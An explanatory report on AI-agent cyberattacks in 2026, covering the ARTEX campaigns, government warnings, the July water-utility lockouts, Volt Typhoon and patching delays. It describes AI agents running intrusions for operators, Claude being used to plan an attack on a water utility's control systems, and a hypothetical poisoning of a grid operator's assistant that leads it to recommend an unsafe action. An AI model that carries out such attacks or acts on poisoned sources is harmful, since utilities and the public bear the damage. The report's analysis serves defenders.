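Eight days later the security company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), which describes a campaign that another Chinese group began on 17 October. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

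Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the server directing them, which the attackers had carelessly left open to outsiders at times. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news site BleepingComputer's article about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim, so the findings depend on CrowdStrike's own account.

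The transcripts show planning and worker agents running several intrusions at once, using DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator steered them, for example by telling them to extract administrators' passwords or find which computers ran security software. In one intrusion, the operator supplied authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. An agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read the victim's email, where it found settings for the remote-access system.

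CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got far enough to plant malware and explore further at nine organisations. Nine out of 200 is a success rate of 4.5 percent, which is poor by most standards, but the group breached all nine in less than two weeks. Bot Mutiny reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East.

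A team working by hand could not have attacked 200 organisations in that time. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that intruders typing their own commands usually managed up to 40 an hour, compared with more than 1,500 with ARTEX. If a skilled team could have attacked 20 of the 200 by hand, with the same 4.5 percent success rate, it would have expected one victim. It would have had to break into nearly half of those 20 to match ARTEX.

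Nine is a safe minimum for serious intrusions, but the real total may be much higher. CrowdStrike also told Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion, which it judged with moderate confidence. Both figures can be right if the attackers gained a first foothold at many organisations but had followed it up at only a few. Kapko's headline describes all 140 as compromised, without separating confirmed cases from probable ones.

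The cost was small for a state. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. If the AI Security Institute's price estimates for its own tests applied, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200, a few days' pay for a skilled hacker, with Claude Opus 4.6. CrowdStrike did not establish which model did the planning in that intrusion, so the actual cost is uncertain.

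### What the official warnings contain and omit

Between mid-November and early December 2026, American and British agencies issued four notices about such attacks. The FBI's alert of 13 November gave the most detail about ARTEX. The FBI warned that the tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. It also noted that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms, although defenders have little time to act on them. There is less evidence that AI helps novices than that it speeds up attacks. Storm-0940, an experienced group, carried out one of the two campaigns that the alert singles out, and the alert does not describe the skill of the attackers in the other, which targeted South Korean institutions.

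Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed on 24 November with a notice titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

CISA disclosed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert sent to subscribers on 1 December, that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA also named four other tools, so removing ARTEX would not end the problem. When Greig asked how many federal agencies were affected, a spokesperson declined to say (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Greig also mentions recent breaches at the departments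 of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but CISA did not connect any of them to AI, and their timing is not evidence that AI was involved.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order directs US agencies to do so, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI added law enforcement to the sectors under attack and advised organisations to automate the first steps of containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and have staff review them afterwards.

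None of the four notices gives the number of successful break-ins. The Hacker News notes that CISA does not separate attempts from intrusions, so "numerous incidents" could mean dozens of stolen databases or dozens of blocked scans. The notices also give no estimate of how many comparable attacks people carried out without AI in the same months, so readers cannot tell how much of the total is new.

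The recorded attacks do not establish a threat to physical equipment. The FBI's technical details of 5 December concern login pages, cloud accounts and web applications, which belong to office IT. When CISA includes critical infrastructure organisations among those affected, the incident may have involved a power company's email but not its turbines.

### Whether speed and number are a new threat

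CISA wrote that these frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they exploit, and Meyers told Kapko much the same. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. The cases support this view. The 2025 group used standard tools, Storm-0940 abused a supplier's access, and Vapor Panda used keys that were years overdue for replacement. If so, the remedies are also familiar and include installing updates, changing old keys, limiting what suppliers can reach, and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

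Other people see the speed and the number of attacks as the threat. A simple formula shows why number matters:

expected victims = number of targets × chance of success per target

Attackers who try 200 targets, with a 4.5 percent chance of success against each, can expect nine victims. If they can attack 2,000 targets, defenders have to cut that chance to 0.45 percent to keep the expected number of victims at nine.

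Agents can also make a break-in at a single target more likely by trying more ways in. Suppose a company has ten possible entry points, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of getting in through each. An intruder with time to try only one has a 1 percent chance of success, while an agent that tries all ten has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. The agent is almost ten times as likely to break in, without using any new technique.

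An attack's speed matters most when the defence depends on a person acting. If an intruder needs three hours to gain privileged access, a company whose staff read the night's alerts at nine in the morning will usually be too late. Microsoft noted that agents also work through weekends and holidays. Automatic defences avoid this delay. The lockouts that stopped Storm-0940's password guessing worked as well at 2,900 attempts a minute as they would have at ten, which supports the FBI's advice on automatic containment.

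The two readings therefore agree on most of the facts. For an organisation that has already closed the familiar weaknesses, "same techniques, only faster" is a fair description of the threat, and good news. For the country as a whole, the number of attempts matters more, because some organisations will always have a forgotten key and it is now practical for attackers to search for them. Supporters of the first reading are right about which defences work, but they have not shown that thousands of organisations can put those defences in place quickly enough.

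Scale is less useful to an attacker who wants one particular victim. The nine organisations where Vapor Panda planted malware were presumably among the weaker of its 200 targets, and a group collecting intelligence can use access to many different ministries. A state that wants hidden access to the power company serving a certain naval base has little use for access elsewhere. Agents help it mainly by trying more routes into that one company and giving its experts more time to work on it.

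### How uncertain attribution distorts the record

The US government has no systematic way to determine whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods, according to an article by Egan and Nie that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, republished in February 2026. Counts of AI-enabled attacks can therefore miss some and wrongly include others. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it took place on Anthropic's own platform, and Egan and Nie expect most such attacks to be much less visible.

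Some AI-enabled attacks go uncounted. A careful attacker can run a private model, remove identifying names from the software and slow the agents down until their activity looks human. The FBI's signs of ARTEX include the word "artex" in file names and in the labels a program sends to the servers it contacts, but attackers can easily change that word. The FBI warns that they may replace such labels with reassuring ones such as "authorized". Known cases therefore over-represent noisy or careless attackers. Vapor Panda, for example, would be much less well documented if it had secured its server.

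Other attacks may be recorded as AI-enabled even though AI made little difference. The FBI's more general signs of AI use are fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found credentials. Ordinary automated programs can do some of this, and programs that guess thousands of passwords a minute are much older than language models. Finding ARTEX on a server shows that the attackers used it, but not whether they would have failed without it. Victims may also prefer to blame AI because a breach is less embarrassing if the attacker was extraordinary, and security companies may do so because fear of a new kind of attack helps them sell protection.

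Trends in recorded attacks are as hard to interpret as totals. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Attackers were certainly adopting ARTEX in those weeks, but investigators were also learning to recognize it, so some of the increase may come from attacks they would have classed as ordinary a month earlier.

A better measure would compare the same attackers before and after they adopted AI. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda that year, so both groups were breaking into organisations long before ARTEX existed. If they now compromise several times as many organisations a month with the same number of people, AI is the most likely reason. If the number has barely changed, the agents have mostly replaced work the groups could already do.

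## From a network intrusion to a physical disruption

An intruder who controls a water utility's office network can read its email, copy its customers' records and lock its billing system, but the water will usually keep flowing. To stop the pumps, the intruder must get past further software and physical barriers, and AI helps with only some of them. In July 2026, attackers disrupted American water systems by going around most of these barriers.

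### What stands between the office and the pumps

A well-run utility keeps its OT on a separate network. Readings pass from the plant to the office, but commands to a controller must go through a guarded gateway. To get past the gateway, an attacker must steal remote-access credentials, break into the gateway itself or take over an operator's workstation, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. Controllers connected directly to the internet have no such gateway, and an attacker who finds one of these controllers may only need to guess a weak password.

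The controllers are the attacker's next difficulty. Offices mostly run a few operating systems that hackers know well, whereas a plant may have PLCs from several manufacturers, bought decades apart, each with its own programming software. Experience with one helps only a little with another. But the controllers' age helps the attacker, because old ones may not support modern security features.

An intruder who reaches a controller does not necessarily know what it controls. The program may refer only to "output 4", and the only record that output 4 is the pump filling the east tank may be in the engineers' drawings or the memory of the person who installed it. Changing settings at random will probably cause a nuisance that staff soon notice. To cause a particular kind of serious harm, the intruder has to understand the physical process, including how fast the tank fills and what the staff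 monitor.

Many plants also have safety interlocks, which stop equipment when a measurement leaves its safe range, regardless of the main program's commands. Suppose an intruder changes the upper limit in a water tank's control program from five metres to fifty. The pump keeps filling the tank past five metres until a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply cuts it off. The switch has no program for the intruder to change. An interlock that is only code in the same controller gives much less protection.

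Attackers have already disabled software protections of this kind. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes a campaign against American water, energy and local government systems that began by March. At one victim, the hackers left the working parts of a control program in place and added code that overrode the instructions keeping the equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that turned off alarms and automatic shutdowns. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, on the result: "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire".

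The last barrier is a person who can work the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers switched off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks of three power companies months earlier, stolen passwords for remote access and studied the control systems. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and reconnecting the lines by hand.

Sometimes only chance keeps a network intrusion from causing physical disruption. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in 2016 the Justice Department charged Iranian hackers over an attack on a small dam near New York City. According to the prosecutors, the intruder's access would normally have let him operate the sluice gate, but workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

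### Which barriers AI lowers

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in critical infrastructure. They conclude that it makes attacks cheaper, faster and possible for more people by helping with tasks from reconnaissance to coordinating multi-stage attacks. The review groups published evidence by mechanism but does not measure how large each mechanism's effect is.

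Those mechanisms weaken some barriers far more than others. If a stolen password or badly configured gateway lets an intruder move from the office network to the plant network, crossing over takes much the same work as the rest of the intrusion, which AI agents already do well. An agent has no path to exploit if the two networks are not connected.

AI probably helps attackers most with unfamiliar controllers, because manufacturers publish manuals and models can read them quickly. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes a January 2026 intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, by an unidentified group that was also attacking Mexican government bodies. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the group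 used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write tools and analyse suppliers' documentation for control systems. A hacker without industrial experience would once have needed a specialist to analyse that documentation.

Understanding one particular plant is harder to automate. An agent can read stolen drawings, but drawings go out of date, and there may be no record that a valve sticks or that the night operator checks a gauge by eye. Thapa and colleagues list conditions that make infrastructure hard to defend, including continuous operation, little time for testing, and an incomplete view of what the system is doing. Some of these conditions also hinder attackers, who cannot rehearse on live pumps without risking discovery and may not be able to tell whether a change had the effect they wanted. A model has completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, but a simulated industrial system has few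 of these undocumented quirks.

AI can help an intruder rewrite a software interlock, but it cannot alter a float switch or stop a worker from turning a valve. However, if AI agents attack fifty towns in one night, there could be too few workers to respond, because the towns may need the same contractors and state response team in the morning.

Utilities may also weaken the barriers by adopting AI. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose staff consult an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident records and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. A tired employee, who was supposed to be the last safeguard, accepts the recommendation and carries it out. The attacker never has to enter the OT network or reach a controller.

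### The water attacks of July 2026

The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and federal agencies had been warning since April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking PLCs. The agencies updated their warning on 22 July, and the attacks in Minnesota began on Sunday, 26 July.

The next morning, an operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a local storage tank. Crews isolated the affected system, restored a backup copy of its software and had the plant running within about 90 minutes. They concluded that hackers were responsible only after learning that other Minnesota towns had similar trouble.

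In Plymouth, a larger city, the attackers took several PLCs that tracked water levels, pressure and pumps offline, but the water supply continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Minnesota's IT agency counted more than 30 community water systems targeted by the attackers on 26 and 27 July.

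The attackers' technique was simple. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a 30 July alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, explains that the hackers connected to controllers exposed to the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Staff could no longer see what the controllers were doing or send them commands. Some controllers only reported measurements, so staff lost a display. Others ran pumps, and the effect depended on whether someone could switch them to manual operation.

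Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of water pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes even if the taps still run, so utilities issue boil-water notices as a precaution. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued one after a pump station failed overnight. CISA (2026) confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", meaning some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a prolonged period.

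The known extent of the attacks grew over the following month. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Michigan and South Dakota were among the states that reported attacks, and there were outages in New Jersey. Sources told CBS News that at least a dozen states were affected (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). In late August, CISA gave the first federal count, more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems targeted in July (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). That count does not measure how many utilities lost control of equipment.

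CISA urged utilities to take exposed PLCs off the internet as soon as possible. It said the attackers were targeting utilities of every size, and that even careful ones should check for cellular modems, which can connect remote pump stations over the mobile-phone network. Operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed a modem without recording it, and routine security scans may miss it. A utility could therefore secure the gateway between its office and its plant and still be exposed through a modem it did not know about.

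Utilities said the attacks did not compromise public health or water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, is among those who think poisoning a supply remotely would be difficult. But Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall attacks hitting so many targets at once and affecting operations, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector. At least one organisation also told the FBI that somebody had altered the control programs at several of its sites. That is more worrying than a changed password, because an operator who is locked out knows at once that something is wrong but may not notice altered code.

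### How firm the attribution to Iran is

By the end of July, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was "likely" behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion, several officials told reporters. The government had still not formally blamed anyone when CPO Magazine's *CISA* reviewed the case on 1 September. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran and said Trump knew exactly who was responsible.

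Some specialists go further than the agencies. Joe Slowik of the intelligence firm Dataminr attributes the attacks to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An expert who spoke anonymously to McLaughlin called the attacks opportunistic and said intelligence linked them to the Guard. The circumstances fit that attribution, since Iran had a motive and hackers affiliated with it had compromised at least 75 controllers in a similar campaign that began in November 2023. Gaudette noticed that in both March and July attackers chose small utilities whose exposed controllers still had default passwords.

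Anyone could copy this pattern. Volz and Londoño (2026) report in *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* that investigators considered whether another group was posing as Iranian to raise tensions, but former intelligence officials thought this unlikely. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* notes that investigators have revised early attributions of industrial attacks before. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence that Iran was responsible for the Minnesota incident.

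Two details point less clearly to Iran. The July attackers targeted different controller models from those listed in the agencies' warning about Iran, and they mostly locked operators out, whereas the earlier campaign had also quietly changed programs. The difference is weak evidence against Iran, because the Iranian-affiliated hackers seemed ready to attack any brand they could reach. Nobody had claimed responsibility by mid-August, which is slightly odd if the purpose was to frighten the American public, as Alex Orleans of the firm Sublime Security thinks Iranian cyberattacks generally aim to do. Iran remains the most probable culprit, but most of the evidence is not public.

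### Whether AI played a part

No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI, and neither of the 30 July alerts mentions it. CPO Magazine says such hackers often use AI tools to write malicious scripts, but does not connect any script to a particular water system. The attack did not need AI, because finding exposed devices and trying default passwords are old techniques, and a programmer could have automated the whole attack ten years ago. WaterISAC, the water industry's organisation for sharing security information, called the tactics unsophisticated.

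The lack of evidence does not rule out the use of AI, since an AI-written script looks much like any other and a small PLC keeps few records of who connected to it. But citing the July attacks as an example of AI-enabled sabotage goes beyond what investigators have reported.

The same caution applies to a British case. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* relays reports that hackers with links to Iran took a power plant in the United Kingdom offline for four days in the same month. That is much longer than Braham's 90 minutes, but the operators may have shut the plant down themselves while they checked their systems, in which case the outage wouldn't show that the intruders could control the machinery. Neither the length of the outage nor the identity of the suspects is evidence that AI helped. A large grid also keeps reserve power for the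 loss of a plant, so a generator can be out for days without any household noticing.

The July attacks show that attackers can interrupt a town's water with a default password. People who think AI is a distraction can point out that changing the password and unplugging the modem would have worked whether or not AI was involved. But the attacks also show how little skill some physical disruptions require, which supports the concern that AI will make them more common. In the autumn campaigns, agents made simple attacks faster and more numerous, and a lockout is about as simple as an attack on OT can be. Those who worry about AI are right that it increases the risk, but it would have saved the July attackers little effort, because ordinary scripts already made the attack easy. AI matters more for attacks that go beyond a lockout.

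### Whether thousands of separate utilities are a protection

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, with different owners and equipment. There is an old and reasonable argument that this fragmentation is itself a defence. An attacker has no central control room to seize, and knowledge of one plant does not carry over to the next, so stopping the country's water would require studying thousands of plants one by one.

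One reply is that the plants are less varied than they look. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology expects the same weakness to exist in all 50 states. "We only have one internet and it's the same equipment for all these victims," The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups because outside firms had installed them. An attacker who works out one customer's setup may then know the setup of every customer of the same firm.

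The other reply is that AI makes the remaining differences cheaper to learn. The total effort of attacking many utilities can be written as

total effort = E + n × S

where E is the effort of learning a type of equipment, n is the number of utilities and S is the extra effort of learning each site. Take some invented figures. If learning the equipment takes 30 working days and each site takes 20, attacking 100 sites takes 2,030 days, or about eight years of work for one person. If AI cuts the work per site to two days, the total is 230 days, less than a year. For a lockout like those in July, S is nearly zero, since the attacker does not need to know what the pump does.

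So diversity gave little protection against the simplest attack, and it protects against more damaging ones only while S stays high. Nobody has measured how far AI reduces S at real plants. S presumably falls most where the utility has good digital records that an intruder can steal, and least where operators keep the knowledge in their heads. It also cannot fall at plants that no one can reach remotely. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote-access technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would cost too much.

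The second half of the argument for decentralisation, that separate systems fail separately, holds up better. When Braham's pump stopped, the neighbouring towns' pumps did not stop with it. An attacker who disrupts 100 small systems therefore causes 100 local problems, most of which a crew can fix by hand. Even if AI multiplies the number of such attacks, the systems remain separate. Companies in the power grid, by contrast, share a network, so a failure in one place can spread.

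### The claim about nine substations

People who warn about the grid often say that losing nine substations could black out the whole country. A substation is a site where transformers change the voltage of electricity and switches route it between lines. The claim comes from an analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. Rebecca Smith described the analysis in the Wall Street Journal in March 2014, after a 2013 attack on a Californian substation damaged 17 transformers. According to people familiar with the analysis, losing nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a very hot day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout.

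When a major substation goes out of service, the power it carried shifts immediately to other lines. If one of those lines now carries too much, automatic equipment disconnects it to prevent damage, and its power shifts to others, which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascade. Operators run the grid so that it can lose any single large component without starting a cascade. They do not guarantee this when several large components are lost at the same time, least of all when demand for air conditioning has already pushed the lines near their limits.

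The claim therefore assumes that the attackers would choose the right nine, since most combinations of nine would not have that effect. They would also have to disable them almost simultaneously, in all three of the largely separate networks that supply the mainland (the eastern, the western and the Texan), on a day of very high demand. The operators' emergency measures, such as cutting off some districts to save the rest, would then have to fail to contain the cascade. FERC did not make the analysis public, so outside engineers could not check how it treated these points. When its acting chairwoman criticised the newspaper for publishing sensitive information, she was not saying that the analysis was wrong.

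The August 2003 blackout offers some evidence for each side. It began with a few line failures in Ohio and a fault in a control-room alarm system, with no attacker involved, and spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A large cascade from a small cause is therefore credible. But the cascade stopped before it took down the whole eastern network, and most customers had power again within two days.

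The length of a blackout would depend largely on whether attackers destroyed equipment or only switched it off. Smith also quoted an internal FERC memo warning that the grid could be down for at least 18 months if attackers destroyed the nine substations and a transformer manufacturer. Large transformers are mostly built to order and can take more than a year to replace. If a hacker only switches equipment off, crews can switch it on again, as they did in Ukraine. To cause a blackout of months through a computer network, a hacker would have to destroy transformers despite the protective devices designed to disconnect them before they are damaged. Nobody has publicly shown that this is possible at nine sites at once.

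The analysis is also more than twelve years old. Later in 2014, FERC approved rules that require owners to identify their most critical substations and protect them against physical attack. The claim is best read as a warning that a few sites matter far more than the rest, not as a forecast of what a cyberattack could do. It also has no bearing on whether AI makes a cyberattack easier.

### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

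The attackers in July showed themselves immediately, but pre-positioning depends on staying undetected. The main known example is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese operation that Microsoft named in 2023. McLaughlin reports that American security officials have warned for years that it could use its access in a conflict such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a related discovery in late 2022, Microsoft detected the hack of a water system in Guam, an American territory in the Pacific with important military bases. American intelligence agencies concluded in the following months that China had orchestrated it, according to The Washington Post's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

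The fullest official account is a joint advisory from February 2024, in which CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers used stolen accounts and administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which made them look like ordinary staff. They took documents about control systems and electrical equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system.

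The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose from their choice of victims and their behaviour inside the networks, which did not resemble ordinary spying. A small water utility, for example, has few secrets that would justify five years of effort. The agencies assessed with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to move into OT and disrupt it. China's government has denied responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the operation to American officials at a private meeting in December 2024.

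Officials have not publicly established how many organisations Volt Typhoon entered, whether defenders have removed it from all of them, or whether it could have caused a serious outage from the positions it held. Most of the confirmed access was to IT systems. From there, an intruder would still have to reach the plant's control systems, understand the plant and defeat its interlocks, and staff could still switch to manual operation. But years of access give an intruder time to overcome the hardest of these barriers, understanding the plant, by collecting drawings and watching how it normally runs.

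Volt Typhoon began years before modern AI agents existed and did not need them for any of this. Agents like those in ARTEX would be poorly suited to staying hidden in a network, because their traffic is conspicuous. They would be more useful for studying stolen files. A model can read thousands of pages of plant documents on the attacker's own computers, where defenders can't see it. With that help, a state that once had only enough engineers to prepare attacks on a few plants could prepare attacks on many more.

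## Where the defence of American infrastructure is slow

Changing a default password takes a few minutes and would have protected many of the water systems that hackers attacked in July 2026. Repairing a flaw in the software can take months, because small utilities depend on outsiders to do it. The speed of the defence also depends on the federal agency that coordinates it, which can order federal departments to act but can only advise towns.

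### From disclosure to repair at a small utility

A town of 4,000 people might have a water plant with two operators, no IT staff and a programmable logic controller (PLC) that a contractor installed nine years ago. If a researcher finds a flaw in that model and follows the practice of coordinated disclosure, she tells the manufacturer privately and keeps quiet while its engineers write a fix. The manufacturer then publishes the fix with a description of the flaw, and CISA usually publishes an advisory too, both of which attackers can read.

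A town may be among the last to learn of a flaw in its plant's controller. The manufacturer sold the controller to a contractor, so it may have no address for the plant. CISA emails its advisories to anyone who subscribes, but the operator then has to spot one model number among dozens of products the plant does not own. If nobody ever listed the plant's equipment, the operator has to open the cabinet to check which model is installed.

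Next, someone has to test the fix. A large power company can load the plant's program onto a spare controller and see whether everything still works after the update. The town's only controller is running the pumps, so the operator phones the contractor, who may look after forty other towns with the same model. The contractor has to check that the town's nine-year-old program will run on the new version, and that the sensors and the operators' screen can still communicate with it.

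The installation might take two hours, but the operators have to time it carefully. They would fill the storage tank first, pick a night when demand is low and have someone ready to run the pumps by hand. In a dry August, demand may not fall low enough on any night.

With invented but plausible figures, the delay might look like this:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Operator learns that the flaw affects the plant | 15 |
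| Contractor becomes available | 20 |
| Contractor tests the fix | 10 |
| Plant waits for a quiet night | 15 |
| Total | 60 |

An AI tool that wrote the fix faster would not shorten any of these steps, because the 60 days start after the manufacturer has finished the fix. An up-to-date equipment list and a maintenance contract with a deadline might remove 30 of those days, and neither needs new technology.

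### The arithmetic of exposure

The town is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the fix:

days exposed = days to patch − days to a working attack

Both counts start when the manufacturer publishes the flaw. If the town patches first, the exposure is zero.

| Days to patch | Days to a working attack | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 1 | 59 |
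| 30 | 1 | 29 |

In the last row, the town has halved its repair time but is exposed for only one day less than before attackers sped up. Attackers now have almost nothing left to gain from speed, since going from one day to one hour adds less than a day of exposure. Any further cut in the town's repair time therefore reduces its exposure by the same amount.

The formula understates exposure when attackers find a flaw before the manufacturer does. If they have a working attack ten days before the fix is released, the town that takes 60 days to install it is exposed for 70 days, and even a utility that installs it immediately is exposed for ten.

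It also treats flaws one at a time. The average number open at once is the number of serious flaws a year times the days each stays open, divided by 365. With six flaws a year, each open for 59 days, the town has about one open flaw at any moment. If AI doubles the number of flaws that people find, the town has about two, and halving the time each stays open brings that back to one.

Attackers use only a fraction of the flaws that suppliers publish. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Microsoft's September 2026 updates covered nearly 1,000 bugs, and that CISA was warning of attacks on two of them. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws under attack, which a small utility can use to decide what to fix first. But CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack on it, so the catalogue is less useful against attackers who need only a day to exploit a flaw.

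### The race to fix PHP in October 2026

PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, details of two flaws in it leaked before the planned disclosure date. The flaws allowed an outsider to run commands on a web server without a password. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and the security firm watchTowr saw attackers trying to exploit the flaws the same day, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that CISA urged everyone to update at once, though it had not yet seen any attacks itself.

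Two security companies retracted claims that they had exploited the PHP flaws, but several experts had found ways to do so by Sunday 25 October, four days after the fix. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on Monday and gave federal civilian agencies until Thursday to patch. An agency that patched on Thursday would have done so eight days after the fix and four days after experts had working exploits.

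Other organisations had no deadline. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services, roughly a quarter, had the fix within six days, by about 27 October. A town with a 60-day cycle would have stayed exposed for 56 days. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline instead, which ends the exposure immediately but also makes the service unavailable. Experts also worried about millions of sites running versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them.

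Alspach (2026) noted in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the feared wave of break-ins had not appeared by 27 October. Security companies mostly reported thousands of failed attempts. CISA's catalogue counts failed attempts as exploitation, so the flaw's listing there does not prove that anyone broke in. The number of days a flaw stays open measures how long attackers have to use it, and most organisations with an open flaw will not be broken into. But six days is too short to rule out intruders who got in quietly and waited.

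### What a bad repair costs

Patching can cause an outage. On 17 November the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, failed during what the NSA called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same explanation.

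The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered arrivals the next day because logging in strains the network more than anything else staff do, according to a source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The disruption lasted three days. Insiders said intelligence work continued throughout, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

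The outage came 27 days after the fixes, so the NSA had hardly rushed by October's standards. It still broke its own network despite its expertise, so the town with one controller has good reason to be careful.

As an invented example, suppose that installing a fix without testing has a 2 percent chance of stopping a water plant for a day, and that a successful attack would stop it for ten. If the chance of such an attack during a month of testing is 0.1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.01 days of water, compared with 0.02 days from installing the fix immediately, so the operators are right to wait. If AI agents raise the chance of an attack to 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.1 days, five times the loss from installing immediately. Testing before installing, which was sensible for decades, could therefore become a mistake without the operators doing anything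 differently.

The NSA's was one of several outages that week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, collected the explanations:

| Date (November 2026) | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | Email and office tools worldwide | Failed server upgrade, traced to a defect in an earlier network fix |
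| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All departures, for over four hours | Network malfunction |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | Software bug |
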